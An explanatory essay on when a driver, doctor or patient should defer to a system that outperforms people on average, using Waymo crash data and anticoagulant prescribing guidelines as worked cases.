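# When a particular person should defer to a system that is better on average

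## What it means for a system to be better on average

Computer systems now drive cars, read medical scans and advise judges on which defendants to release before trial. Researchers usually compare such a system with people by adding up results over many cases, and on a growing number of tasks the system does better. Such a result does not settle the narrower question of whether a particular driver or doctor should defer to a system that outperforms people like them on average.

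Deferring to a system means acting on its answer instead of one's own. Whether this makes sense depends on what went into the average. A system can be better on average and still do worse than a human for a particular driver, patient or kind of case. The person concerned can sometimes tell when this is happening, but there are also cases where nobody can.

The particular person may be the decider, who can make the decision or pass it to the system, such as a driver, judge or doctor. They may also be the subject, the person the decision is about, such as a patient or defendant. A decider wants to know whether to hand over the decision, while a subject wants to know who should make it and often has no choice.

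### Deciders, subjects and cases

Suppose a car's software crashes less often per mile than human drivers do on average. Drivers differ in how safely they drive, and the human average includes drunk drivers as well as sober ones, so a careful driver may still crash less often than the software.

A system's performance can also vary between subjects. A program that reads photographs of skin could be more accurate than doctors overall but less accurate on dark skin, if its makers trained it mostly on pictures of light skin. Performance can vary between cases even when the people are the same. With the same driver and passengers, software that is excellent on a dry motorway may be poor at temporary roadworks in the snow.

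The evidence a person needs depends on which of these they have in mind. A driver who claims to be unusually skilled needs a record of their own driving. A patient needs results for similar patients. Someone who plans to take the wheel in snow needs to know how the software performs in snow. They also have to notice when to take over, which is easy when it snows but may not be when the software has misread a lane marking.

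### Terms and notation

A system is better on average when its mean result over a whole population of cases is better than the humans' mean result. Somebody has to choose the population, the humans and the scoring method, and the scoring method alone can change which decision is best. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) shows why. If everyone with the same recorded data forms one group, and q is the share of that group who turn out to have an illness, the best decision for the group depends only on q and the scoring method. If all errors count equally, the best rule is to treat when q is above 50%. If a missed illness counts nine times as much as a needless treatment, the average penalty per patient is 1 − q for treating and 9q for not treating, so the best rule is to treat when q is above 10%. A group with a 30% risk goes untreated under the first method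 and is treated under the second. A patient who weighs the two errors differently from the scorer may therefore have good reason to give little weight to the system's better average.

Conditional performance is how well the system or the human does within a stated group of people or cases. A reference class is the group whose record someone uses to estimate a chance for one person or case. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives the example of an insurer who wants to know the chance that Alice will die within a year. The insurer could look at 65-year-old women with high blood pressure, but could also group Alice with others by weight, job or vaccination history, and each grouping tends to give a different figure. A class that matched her in everything would contain only Alice, so it would provide no statistics. Philosophers call this the reference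 class problem, and Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, not just the one that equates probability with frequency.

One response is to reject reference classes altogether. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who objected in 1942 that a delinquent from a group with 80% reoffending does not have an 80% chance of reoffending, because he either will or won't, for reasons that lie in his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection by arguing that if every patient is unique, clinicians have nothing to go on either, since they also choose treatments by what happened to earlier patients. Hill seems right. A driver can fairly object to being lumped in with all drivers, but the driver's claim to be better than the software still rests on some record, even if it is only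 the driver's own.

The quantity that the decider needs is the switching effect, the change in outcome when the system decides instead of the human. Write Y_S for the outcome if the system decides and Y_H for the outcome if the human does, with higher numbers better, and let x stand for whatever features describe the decider, the subject and the case. Then

Δ(x) = E[Y_S − Y_H | X = x],

which is the average gain from switching among cases with features x. Average superiority means that Δ(x) is positive when averaged over the whole population, with each x weighted by how common it is. If Δ(x) varies with x, there is effect heterogeneity. Where it is negative, there is an exception: a person, group or kind of case for which the human does better. Each case plays out only once, with one decider, so researchers can estimate Δ for groups but cannot observe it for an individual.

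This gives the decider a simple rule, which is to hand over the decision when Δ is positive for the features she can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models handoff, the passing of a decision from human to system or back, using essentially this rule. In the model, a person sorts situations into categories that she cannot divide further, and in each category compares her own expected loss with the machine's. For instance, a driver may be unable to tell a road with a hidden driveway from one without, while the car may not know that there is a big sports event nearby. The model assumes that the person knows, from experience or from other users, which of the two does better in each category, which is a lot to assume in practice.

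### A worked example

Suppose a system gives the right answer in 90% of cases and humans do so in 85%. The system scores 94% on common cases, which make up four fifths of the total, and 74% on the uncommon fifth, while humans score 85% on both. The system's average is 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 74 = 90%, but it is 9 points better than humans on the common cases and 11 points worse on the uncommon ones. Sending the uncommon cases to humans raises overall accuracy to 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 85 = 92.2%, which is better than either could do alone.

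So far every human has scored 85%. Now their scores range from 75% to 95% and still average 85%. For simplicity, we assume that each person is equally accurate in common and uncommon cases and can tell the two kinds of case apart.

| Human's own accuracy | Keeps every case | Hands over every case | Hands over only the common cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.0% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| 85% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
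| 92% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 94.2% |

The best humans, at 95%, should hand over nothing, because they beat the system even in the cases it handles well. The person at 92% is better than the system overall but should still give it the common cases, which make up four fifths of her work. Even the weakest human should keep the uncommon cases, though the gain is so small that sorting them would hardly be worth the effort. The thresholds that matter are 94% and 74%, the system's performance in common and uncommon cases. Its 90% average matters only to someone who must hand over everything or nothing.

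A system can be worth using even if it is worse on average than the person using it. Greenwood and colleagues work through sixteen equally likely situations, which the human can sort into four categories, and measure loss as the squared distance from the right action. A machine built to do well in every situation has an average loss of 202, nearly the same as the human's 204. If the human lets this machine decide in three of her four categories, the pair's average loss falls to about 54. If the designer instead builds the machine for those three categories alone, the pair's loss falls to about 5. Used alone in all sixteen situations, this second machine would have an average loss of about 268, much worse than the human's.

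### When an exception is useful

An exception should change what someone does only if it exists and if the decider can recognise it before learning the outcome.

The averages don't show whether there is a kind of case in which the human does better. A system that scored 90% in both kinds of case would have the same average as the one in the example, and the 85% human would then have no reason to keep any of the decisions. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) proves a general version of this, assuming that the combined result in each kind of case lies somewhere between the human's and the algorithm's. If one of the two is at least as good as the other in every kind of case, no way of combining them can beat the better one.

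The harder condition is recognizing which cases to keep. If the person in the example kept a random fifth of the cases, accuracy would fall from 90% to 89%. Donahue and colleagues show that giving the human's judgement the same weight in every case also fails to beat the better of the human and the system, whatever the weight.

Real people will sort cases better than chance but imperfectly. In the example, a person who is right 85% of the time raises expected accuracy by 11 points on each uncommon case she keeps and lowers it by 9 on each common case she keeps by mistake. Keeping cases therefore helps only if more than 45% of those she keeps are uncommon. Suppose she keeps all the uncommon cases but also a quarter of the common ones. Overall accuracy is then 90.4%, and nearly all of the possible gain is lost. If she keeps half of the common ones, accuracy falls to 88.6%, and she would have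 done better to hand every case to the system.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a recognisable exception, which Recht retells. A statistical table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who has seen the leg should ignore the table. The broken leg is private information, a relevant fact that the human has and the system does not. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts. He also pointed out that one can record how often they are right when they say a case is different, and that if they are still less accurate than the table in those cases, their claim deserves no weight.

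Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into a formal condition for yes-or-no questions. The existence of broken-leg cases means only that the human is sometimes right where the algorithm is wrong. For the human to add anything, the final decision must also be right more often than wrong when it sides with the human against the algorithm. In their words, the human must identify broken legs "more often than fabricating exceptions". When the algorithm is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always follows an answer they agree on, this condition is necessary and sufficient for the pair to be more accurate than either alone.

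A system's stated confidence may not show which cases it is more likely to get wrong, even if the system is calibrated, meaning that events given probability p happen in a share p of such cases. Calibration can hold over a whole population and fail in part of it. If the system in the example attached 90% confidence to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but someone who could see that a case was uncommon would know that the true figure was 74%. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes or no. They prove that any such rule is less accurate than the worst party in some settings, unless it in effect always follows the same party. The only safe departure is to follow another party who is certain. A broken leg, unlike a hunch, comes close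 to giving that certainty. To do better, someone has to learn from past cases how the human's errors and the system's errors are related.

### One person's choice and a rule for everyone

A person deciding whether to defer to a system may know things about herself that an employer or regulator cannot check. She can be right to act on that knowledge even if a rule letting everyone do the same would make results worse.

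Suppose people must hand over either all of their decisions or none to the system, which is 90% accurate. One fifth of them score 95% and the rest 82.5%, which keeps the human average at 85%. If everyone hands over, accuracy is 90%. If only the top fifth opt out, it rises to 91%. But if a quarter of the others also opt out, wrongly believing they belong at the top, it falls to 89.5%. An institution that cannot tell these people from the top fifth does better to make everyone hand over, although this lowers accuracy by five points for a person who really does score 95%.

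A good average across a workforce can also mislead an individual about how working with the system would affect them. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. Suppose half the people score 75% on their own, the other half score 95%, and the system scores 90%. If the weaker half copy the system and the stronger half ignore it, the group averages 92.5%. That is higher than the system's score and the 85% that people averaged on their own, although nobody has done better than the higher of their own score and the system's.

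A system that is better on average can still be worse for some of the people it is used on. In an invented example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 0.75 grades on average, and an algorithm is off by 0.5. Doctors who use the algorithm, and rely on it more where it is stronger, reduce the average error to 0.45. The error falls from 1.15 to 0.44 for half the patients, but rises from 0.35 to 0.46 for the other half, whom the doctors already graded well. The hospital clearly gains from the algorithm, but the patients in the second half would be right to prefer the doctor alone. Under the same assumptions as before, Donahue and colleagues prove that whenever a combined system beats both the human and the algorithm on average, at least one group is no better off than with the unaided human. That group need not be worse off, because a rule that left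 its cases entirely to the doctor would keep its error at 0.35, but the rule would have to identify those patients.

Better statistics help institutions more than they help any one person. The paper *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many people but cannot solve it for one individual. Roth and colleagues give the example of a man they call Kasey. Two equally good models agree on 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%, so their agreement about everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues propose that, because there are few people like him, an institution can send them to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. That seems a good answer for Kasey, whom the institution can identify because the models disagree about him, but it doesn't help a person who would do better with a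 human and whose records look just like those of people who would not.

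## Robotaxis and the careful driver

Waymo carries passengers in several US cities in cars with nobody at the wheel. Unlike most of its rivals, it publishes how many miles those cars drive, so outsiders can work out how often they crash. Many people will want to say that the software may drive better than the average driver but not better than they do, and a driver can use these figures to check that claim. The particular person in this section is the decider, a driver who could make a trip herself or take a robotaxi. She is also one of the subjects, along with her passengers and everyone else on the road.

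### The crash record

The main independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024, leaving out freeways because the driverless cars didn't use them. The Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, over 222 billion miles. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

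A lot depends on what counts as a crash. During most of that period, US regulators required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 incidents across all companies. These judgements are subjective, but counting the maybes raises Waymo's crash rate. They make up 39 of its 64 crashes, and without them the rate would be about 0.5 per million miles.

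Waymo's own, more recent figures, released in September 2026, cover 271 million driverless miles up to the end of June. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. An injury crash is any crash in which someone is reported hurt, inside or outside the Waymo car. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. A company assessing its own product deserves some suspicion, but the crash counts come from reports that regulators require, and Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes using their own method and older data.

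The results for each city, in crashes per million miles, look less tidy:

| Area | Waymo, all reportable crashes (IIHS, 2021–24) | Humans, same measure | Waymo, injury crashes (own data, to June 2026) | Humans, same measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
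| Atlanta | – | – | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All areas | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Humans do slightly better than Waymo in the early IIHS data for Austin, but this exception is almost certainly noise. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.4 and 13 per million miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, and its injury crash rate is 84% below the human one.

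In San Francisco, Waymo's advantage is the smallest of the three larger samples in the IIHS study, at 35%, and the largest in the company's own data, at 90%. The gap comes mostly from different estimates of the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues put the rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the first figure to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference is probably geography, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark is weighted towards the dense districts where its cars work. Neither choice is a mistake, but the two would give a driver who rarely leaves the suburbs very different ideas of her own risk.

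### How a careful driver compares

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones, as well as people who passed their test last month. Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that a vehicle as safe as the average driver is statistically "somewhere between drunk and sober". Teoh and colleagues accept the point. They compared Waymo with how people actually drive, not with how well a person could drive.

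Goodall answers that second question with data from a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 American drivers and recorded about 30 million miles. Analysts looked for risk factors such as distraction and fatigue in every crash and in 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. Goodall calls drivers "model" drivers when they are sober, rested, attentive and cautious. People were driving this way in 12.3% of crashes and in an estimated 18.7% of ordinary driving. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.66, so model drivers crash at about two thirds of the average rate.

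If the same ratio holds for the crashes in the IIHS study, a careful driver has about 2.7 crashes per million miles, still more than twice Waymo's 1.28. The ratio may not hold exactly, because Goodall's crashes include low-speed bumps that did no damage. Nearly all of the improvement came from paying attention, and sobriety made almost no difference to the overall rate, presumably because few people in the sample drove drunk. Careful drivers could have a bigger advantage in serious crashes, where I expect drinking and speeding to matter more.

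In Goodall's data, people driving with a child in the back seat had a crash rate close to the software's. They crashed at a third of the average rate, which would be about 1.35 per million miles on the IIHS scale. Some of that may be because of when and where parents drive with children. The gap between human drivers and the software also looks smaller in San Francisco than it does overall. Two thirds of the human rate there is 1.6, about the same as Waymo's 1.56, although Waymo's figure is based on 25 crashes and the human one includes the suburbs.

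Waymo has tested its software against an even more demanding standard, a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with either the software or the model driver replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and the software of the time avoided 75%. Waymo says no such driver exists, so there is no mileage from which to calculate a real crash rate. The test also starts when the danger appears, so it leaves out whatever a good driver does to avoid danger beforehand.

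Waymo's advantage is almost as large when the comparison is limited to people with newer cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The same standard already applies to human drivers in law, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. In June 2026 the government opened a consultation on the detailed principles. In comments to the government on how such principles might be used, the safety charity RoSPA warned that aggregate comparisons can hide important differences, because human performance varies with experience,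 impairment and conditions.

### Which drivers to count

A driver who objects to being compared with the average human driver is asking for a narrower reference class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic advice, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rules out the class of all drivers if there are good figures for careful ones, and it also rules out any class too narrow to have figures.

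The rule often fails to pick a single class. Suppose the driver is attentive and lives in San Francisco. The IIHS data give 2.40 crashes per million miles for drivers in that area, and Goodall's ratio gives about 2.7 for attentive drivers across all the areas. Neither class contains the other, and there are no figures for people who belong to both. Hájek replies to Reichenbach that no class is privileged. The driver has one chance of crashing given that she lives in San Francisco and another given that she is attentive, and no further fact makes either one her real chance. That seems right, but as Hájek recognises, she still has to act on some figure.

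Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, also holds that every probability depends on what the person making the prediction chose to look at, and proposes calibration as the practical test. An insurer with thousands of customers can check whether its predictions add up to the number of crashes that happen. A single driver will probably have at most two crashes in a decade, which is too few to check a prediction well.

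The choice is therefore a trade-off between relevance and sample size. The IIHS figure for all human drivers is based on about 900,000 crash involvements, but it includes everyone the careful driver wants to leave out. Her own record is the most relevant evidence, but it may contain no crashes. If she drives 12,000 miles a year, ten years without a crash is 120,000 miles. On their own, those miles are compatible at the usual 95% level with any true rate up to 25 crashes per million miles, six times the average. She needs a way to use both kinds of evidence.

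### What a clean record is worth

By switching to a robotaxi, a driver avoids as many crashes per million miles as her own crash rate minus the robotaxi's rate of 1.28. Switching would increase her crashes only if her own rate is below about 32% of the average, or between 25% and 40% given the uncertainty in the IIHS ratio. Goodall's model driver, at 67% of the average, is well above that threshold and would crash less by switching.

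Good driving also can't prevent every crash. Human drivers are rear-ended in two-vehicle crashes 0.43 times per million miles. A driver who never caused a crash but was rear-ended at that rate would already reach a third of her 1.28 per million miles.

A clean record, which many drivers will point to, is weak evidence that someone drives as safely as Waymo. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, an average driver who covers 12,000 miles a year expects 4.06 × 0.12 = 0.49 crashes in a decade. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, that driver's chance of having none is e^−0.49, or 61%. A driver exactly as good as Waymo has an 86% chance, which is only 1.4 times as high, and even someone who crashes at twice the average rate has a 38% chance.

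To combine the record with the average, we can start with a guess about how crash rates vary between drivers and update it. A convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which has a mean m and a shape a. The lower the shape, the more drivers differ from one another. After k crashes in t million miles, the best estimate of the driver's rate is

(a + k) / (a/m + t).

With a mean of 4.06 crashes per million miles and a shape of 1, the starting guess carries as much weight as a record of one crash in 246,000 miles. A decade without a crash, at 120,000 miles, lowers the estimate to 1 / (0.246 + 0.12) = 2.7, which happens to match the figure for Goodall's model driver. Reaching 1.28 takes about 45 years without a crash.

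The answer changes a lot with the shape:

| Shape | Share of drivers better than Waymo | Estimate after a clean decade | Clean years needed to reach 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (drivers more alike) | 13% | 3.3 | 89 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 | 45 |
| 0.5 (drivers less alike) | 43% | 2.1 | 22 |

If drivers differ greatly in how often they crash, a clean record is better evidence that someone is a safe driver. But the distribution of crash rates among drivers is an assumption. Goodall found no public data for estimating how those rates vary between individuals. The camera study recorded only 1,148 crashes among 3,546 people, so a large share had none, and insurers who combine mileage with claims generally don't share their data.

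Under all three assumptions, some drivers are better than the software, and with a shape of 0.5 nearly half are, but they are hard to identify. With that shape, a driver with a clean ten-year record has a 57% chance of being better than Waymo. Her estimated crash rate, 2.1, is still higher than Waymo's, because if she is worse, she may be much worse. If she wants to minimise expected crashes, she should switch even though she is probably the better driver.

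Other evidence can shorten the wait. A driver who knows she is always sober and attentive could start from 2.7 instead of 4.06, and with a shape of 1 she would need 34 clean years. But careful drivers are probably more alike than drivers in general, which would lengthen the wait. A single crash adds 65 years, whatever the shape. The calculation also assumes she drives only on the kind of road in the IIHS study. If half her miles are on freeways, where crashes are rarer, the 45 years could become nearly 90. Near misses and hard braking are much more common than crashes, so a few years of data on them would be more informative, though Goodall warns that using them instead of crashes might make the estimates less accurate.

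It is harder for a driver to match Waymo on injury crashes. In Waymo's data, a driver breaks even with an injury-crash rate of 18% of the human average. With a shape parameter of 1, a driver would need about a century without an injury crash for their expected rate to fall that low.

### How drivers rate themselves

Most drivers judge their own safety without doing this calculation. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) surveyed a representative panel of Americans in the summer of 2025. According to AAA Western and Central New York's *AAA Report*, 78% believed they drove more safely than others and 60% thought they handled distractions better. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, found that people who rated their driving skill more highly were also more likely to report speeding on freeways, running red lights and tailgating, so confidence in one's skill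 is not a good sign.

Most drivers can be safer than average, because a minority of very bad drivers raises the average crash rate. If crash rates follow an exponential distribution (a shape of 1), 63% of drivers have a rate below the mean. But no more than half can be safer than the median driver. Goodall describes a survey by Nees in which 81% of 504 people said they were safer than the median driver. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 74% of drivers.

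With a shape of 1, a driver who really was safer than 74% of others would have about 1.22 crashes per million miles, just better than Waymo. Half the respondents therefore placed themselves at or above the level where it would make sense to keep driving, but only about a quarter of drivers can be there. If the respondents were typical drivers, nearly half of those who placed themselves that high must be wrong. With a shape of 2, even a driver who was right about the 74% would do better to switch.

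### Other roads and other people

These comparisons apply to the places where Waymo drives. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Its published comparisons still cover only surface streets, in cities with little snow. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) found that human injury crash rates on freeways were nearly 3.5 times higher in Atlanta than in Phoenix. A commuter who drives mostly on freeways may have a low crash rate because of the roads she uses, so she can't fairly compare it with Waymo's rate on city streets.

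People may also handle some situations better than robotaxis do. *Driverless cars can be unnerving, but what does Waymo's safety research say?* (Turnbull, 2026) mentions reports from Atlanta of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses and driving into a crime scene and floodwater. These reports are poor evidence about overall safety, since the totals already include any crashes that resulted. But a person can often recognise a flooded road in advance, so it is a more usable exception to deferring than a general belief in one's own skill.

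The results also don't carry over to the driver assistance systems that people can buy in their own cars. IIHS notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that those systems need a human who stays alert and ready to take over, and that many drivers trust them too much.

The driver's choice also affects people who have no say in it. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists. Someone who keeps driving because she overrates herself puts pedestrians and cyclists at risk as well as herself. Goodall cites an argument by Sparrow and Howard that self-driving vehicles should be compulsory once they are safer than average for other road users. Such a rule would stop the few drivers who are better than the software from driving, which would make the people around them slightly less safe. But a typical good driver's record is too short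 to show that she is one of those few.

A driver who takes a robotaxi instead of her own car also adds some empty miles to the road, when the robotaxi drives with nobody in it, and these endanger other people. The car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study. At the IIHS rates, total crashes wouldn't rise unless a robotaxi drove more than 3.2 miles for every mile it replaced of an average driver's. For Goodall's model driver, the limit is 2.1 miles. Waymo doesn't publish how many of its miles are empty. If about half are, a careful driver who switches makes almost no difference to total crashes, though she may still be safer herself.

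## Heart patients and guidelines written for the average patient

Atrial fibrillation is a common irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting, prevent about two thirds of these strokes, but they can also cause life-threatening bleeding. Doctors can use a points score that predicts stroke risk to decide which patients should take anticoagulants, but they often depart from it. This section considers a patient whose doctor's recommendation conflicts with the score.

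The best-known score, CHADS2, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. US guidelines from 2006 and 2008 recommended anticoagulants for patients with two points or more, and allowed aspirin alone for the rest. Doctors now mostly use a longer version called CHA2DS2-VASc, and the American Academy of Family Physicians recommends anticoagulants at a score of two or more. Both scores predict strokes, but neither includes a way to weigh a patient's risk of bleeding.

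### How doctors used the score

In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) asked whether doctors who depart from the score know something useful that it leaves out. They studied about 113,000 patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation who were treated by nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health system between 2002 and 2013. They used the first mention of the score in each doctor's notes to estimate when that doctor started using it.

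Before they first mentioned the score, doctors prescribed anticoagulants to about half their patients, almost regardless of how the patients scored. Afterwards, prescriptions fell by 4.9 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 percentage points for high-scoring ones. Doctors who had mentioned the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases. Patients with scores of four or more, who had the highest risk of stroke, were slightly less likely to get anticoagulants than patients with scores of two or three.

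These departures could be good medicine, since a doctor may notice that a patient is frail or keeps falling. Comparing patients who took the drug with those who didn't would not show whether the departures helped, because doctors chose who got it. The researchers needed to know how much the drug helps different kinds of patient.

### Estimating effects for different kinds of patient

The quantity they needed is the conditional average effect,

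τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

which has the same form as the switching effect Δ(x), with Y(1) for a patient's outcome with the drug and Y(0) for the outcome without it. If the guideline recommends the drug and the doctor would withhold it, the two effects are the same. If the doctor would prescribe it against the guideline, the switching effect is −τ(x). When they agree, it is zero.

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to the drug at random, so the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated patients with features x estimates τ(x). But few patients in a trial share the same long list of features, so researchers have usually compared subgroups one variable at a time, such as men and women, then patients with and without diabetes.

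*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* notes that guidelines have long warned against relying on such comparisons, which produce both false positives and false negatives. If a drug works equally well for everyone and researchers make 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one looks significant. Real differences are also easy to miss. The difference between the effects in two halves of a trial has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so a trial with an 80% chance of detecting its average effect has only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size between the halves.

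Even when subgroup results are correct, a patient belongs to several subgroups whose results can conflict, which is known as the reference class problem. For a 78-year-old man with diabetes and normal blood pressure, the result for his age could suggest a large benefit and the result for his blood pressure a small one. He can't simply add the results up, because risk factors tend to cluster in the same patients, as *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* points out.

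The 2020 PATH (Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity) statement gives guidance on using many patient features together. *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020) presents it as a response to the reference class problem. The paper notes that evidence-based medicine has traditionally treated the whole trial population as the reference class, despite a widespread belief that patients respond differently to treatment.

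One approach, risk modelling, predicts each patient's risk without treatment and then estimates the effect of treatment at each level of risk. The same relative effect gives a larger absolute benefit to patients at higher risk. If anticoagulants prevent 68% of strokes at every level of risk, they prevent 1.4 strokes a year among 100 patients with a 2% risk, and 6.8 among 100 patients with a 10% risk. Suppose they also cause 1.8 extra bleeds per 100 patients, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke. The low-risk patients are then slightly worse off with the drug and the high-risk patients are much better off. Benefit and harm are equal at a stroke risk of 1.8 / 0.68 = 2.6%. Low-risk patients can therefore be exceptions even if the drug has the same relative effect in everyone. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* reports a comparison of two kinds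 of blood-pressure drug in which patients at low risk of a heart attack gained almost nothing in absolute terms from taking one rather than the other.

Effect modelling is used to search directly for features that change how well a treatment works. It could reveal a gene that stops a drug from working, which risk modelling would miss if the gene didn't affect the risk without treatment. It is also more likely to produce false findings from chance patterns. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* describes two protections against this. Researchers can penalise the model for large differences in treatment effect between patients, which shrinks the estimates of those differences towards zero, or they can use one set of data to find the subgroups and another to estimate their effects.

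Using separate data in this way is called honest sample splitting. Suppose researchers search 20 subgroups in which a drug works equally well, and each estimate has a standard error of two points. The subgroup with the best result will, on average, look 3.7 points better than it is. If the researchers then estimate that subgroup's effect in data they didn't use to choose it, the exaggeration disappears. But splitting the data leaves fewer patients for each step, and trials are often too small already.

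Abaluck and colleagues applied a demanding version of this check to an effect model. They pooled eight trials of anticoagulants and combined a penalised regression with a causal forest, which averages many decision trees that each sort patients into groups with different treatment effects. They then predicted the effects in each trial from a model fitted to the other seven. For every extra point of benefit predicted, patients in the held-out trial gained about half a point (standard error 0.13). The differences between patients were therefore real, but the model's estimates of them were too large, so the researchers scaled down the predicted differences.

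In the 2022 revision of the paper, the drug prevents about six strokes a year per 100 patients at the high end of the range (patients who benefit more than 90% of others do) and about three at the low end. The CHADS2 score accounts for half of this variation. For bleeding, the researchers found no differences between patients that held up in other trials, so they assumed the same added risk for everyone, 1.8 extra bleeds a year per 100 patients.

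### Were the doctors right to depart from it?

With these estimates, Abaluck and colleagues could calculate what would have happened to the veterans if the same number had received the drug but someone had chosen them differently. Converted to numbers per 10,000 patients in the first year, the results in the 2022 revision are:

| How to choose the half who get the drug | Strokes prevented | Bleeds caused |
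|---|---|---|
| The doctors' actual choices | 202 | 93 |
| At random | 204 | 93 |
| Highest CHADS2 scores | 230 | 93 |
| Highest predicted benefit | 247 | 93 |

The doctors did no better than chance. Following the CHADS2 score strictly would have prevented 14% more strokes, and following the model 22% more. (In the 2021 version of the paper, the gains were 18% and 24%.) Making every doctor aware of the score but free to ignore it would have brought an improvement of only about 1%.

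The researchers concluded that measurable differences in the drug's effect did not justify most of the departures from the guidelines. They looked for signs that doctors were using information that the model lacked. In the trials, the kinds of patients doctors preferred to treat did not benefit more than the model predicted. Adding records of falls, liver disease, alcohol abuse and many other conditions explained little more of the doctors' choices. Doctors often say they worry about bleeding, but Abaluck and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors' estimates of how often the drug causes brain bleeds were more than ten times too high.

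That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the drug adds the same risk of bleeding for everyone. The same team dropped that assumption in a later paper, *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025). They estimated that the veterans had a 5.0% risk of bleeding even without the drug, compared with 2.7% for the untreated patients in the trials. Trials usually exclude high-risk patients, so they offer little evidence about the people doctors worry about most. The veterans who stood to gain the most from stroke prevention also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding.

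The paper compares two assumptions. One is that the extra bleeding the drug causes is unrelated to how much it reduces strokes. The other is that the extra bleeding is proportional to the patient's existing bleeding risk. Suppose a patient has a 10% bleeding risk and regards a bleed and a stroke as equally bad, and the drug prevents three strokes per 100 patients like her. If it causes 1.8 extra bleeds per 100 for everyone, she should take it. But if the extra bleeding is proportional to risk and averages 1.8 per 100 among patients whose average risk is 5%, she faces 3.6 extra bleeds per 100, and her doctor is right to withhold the drug.

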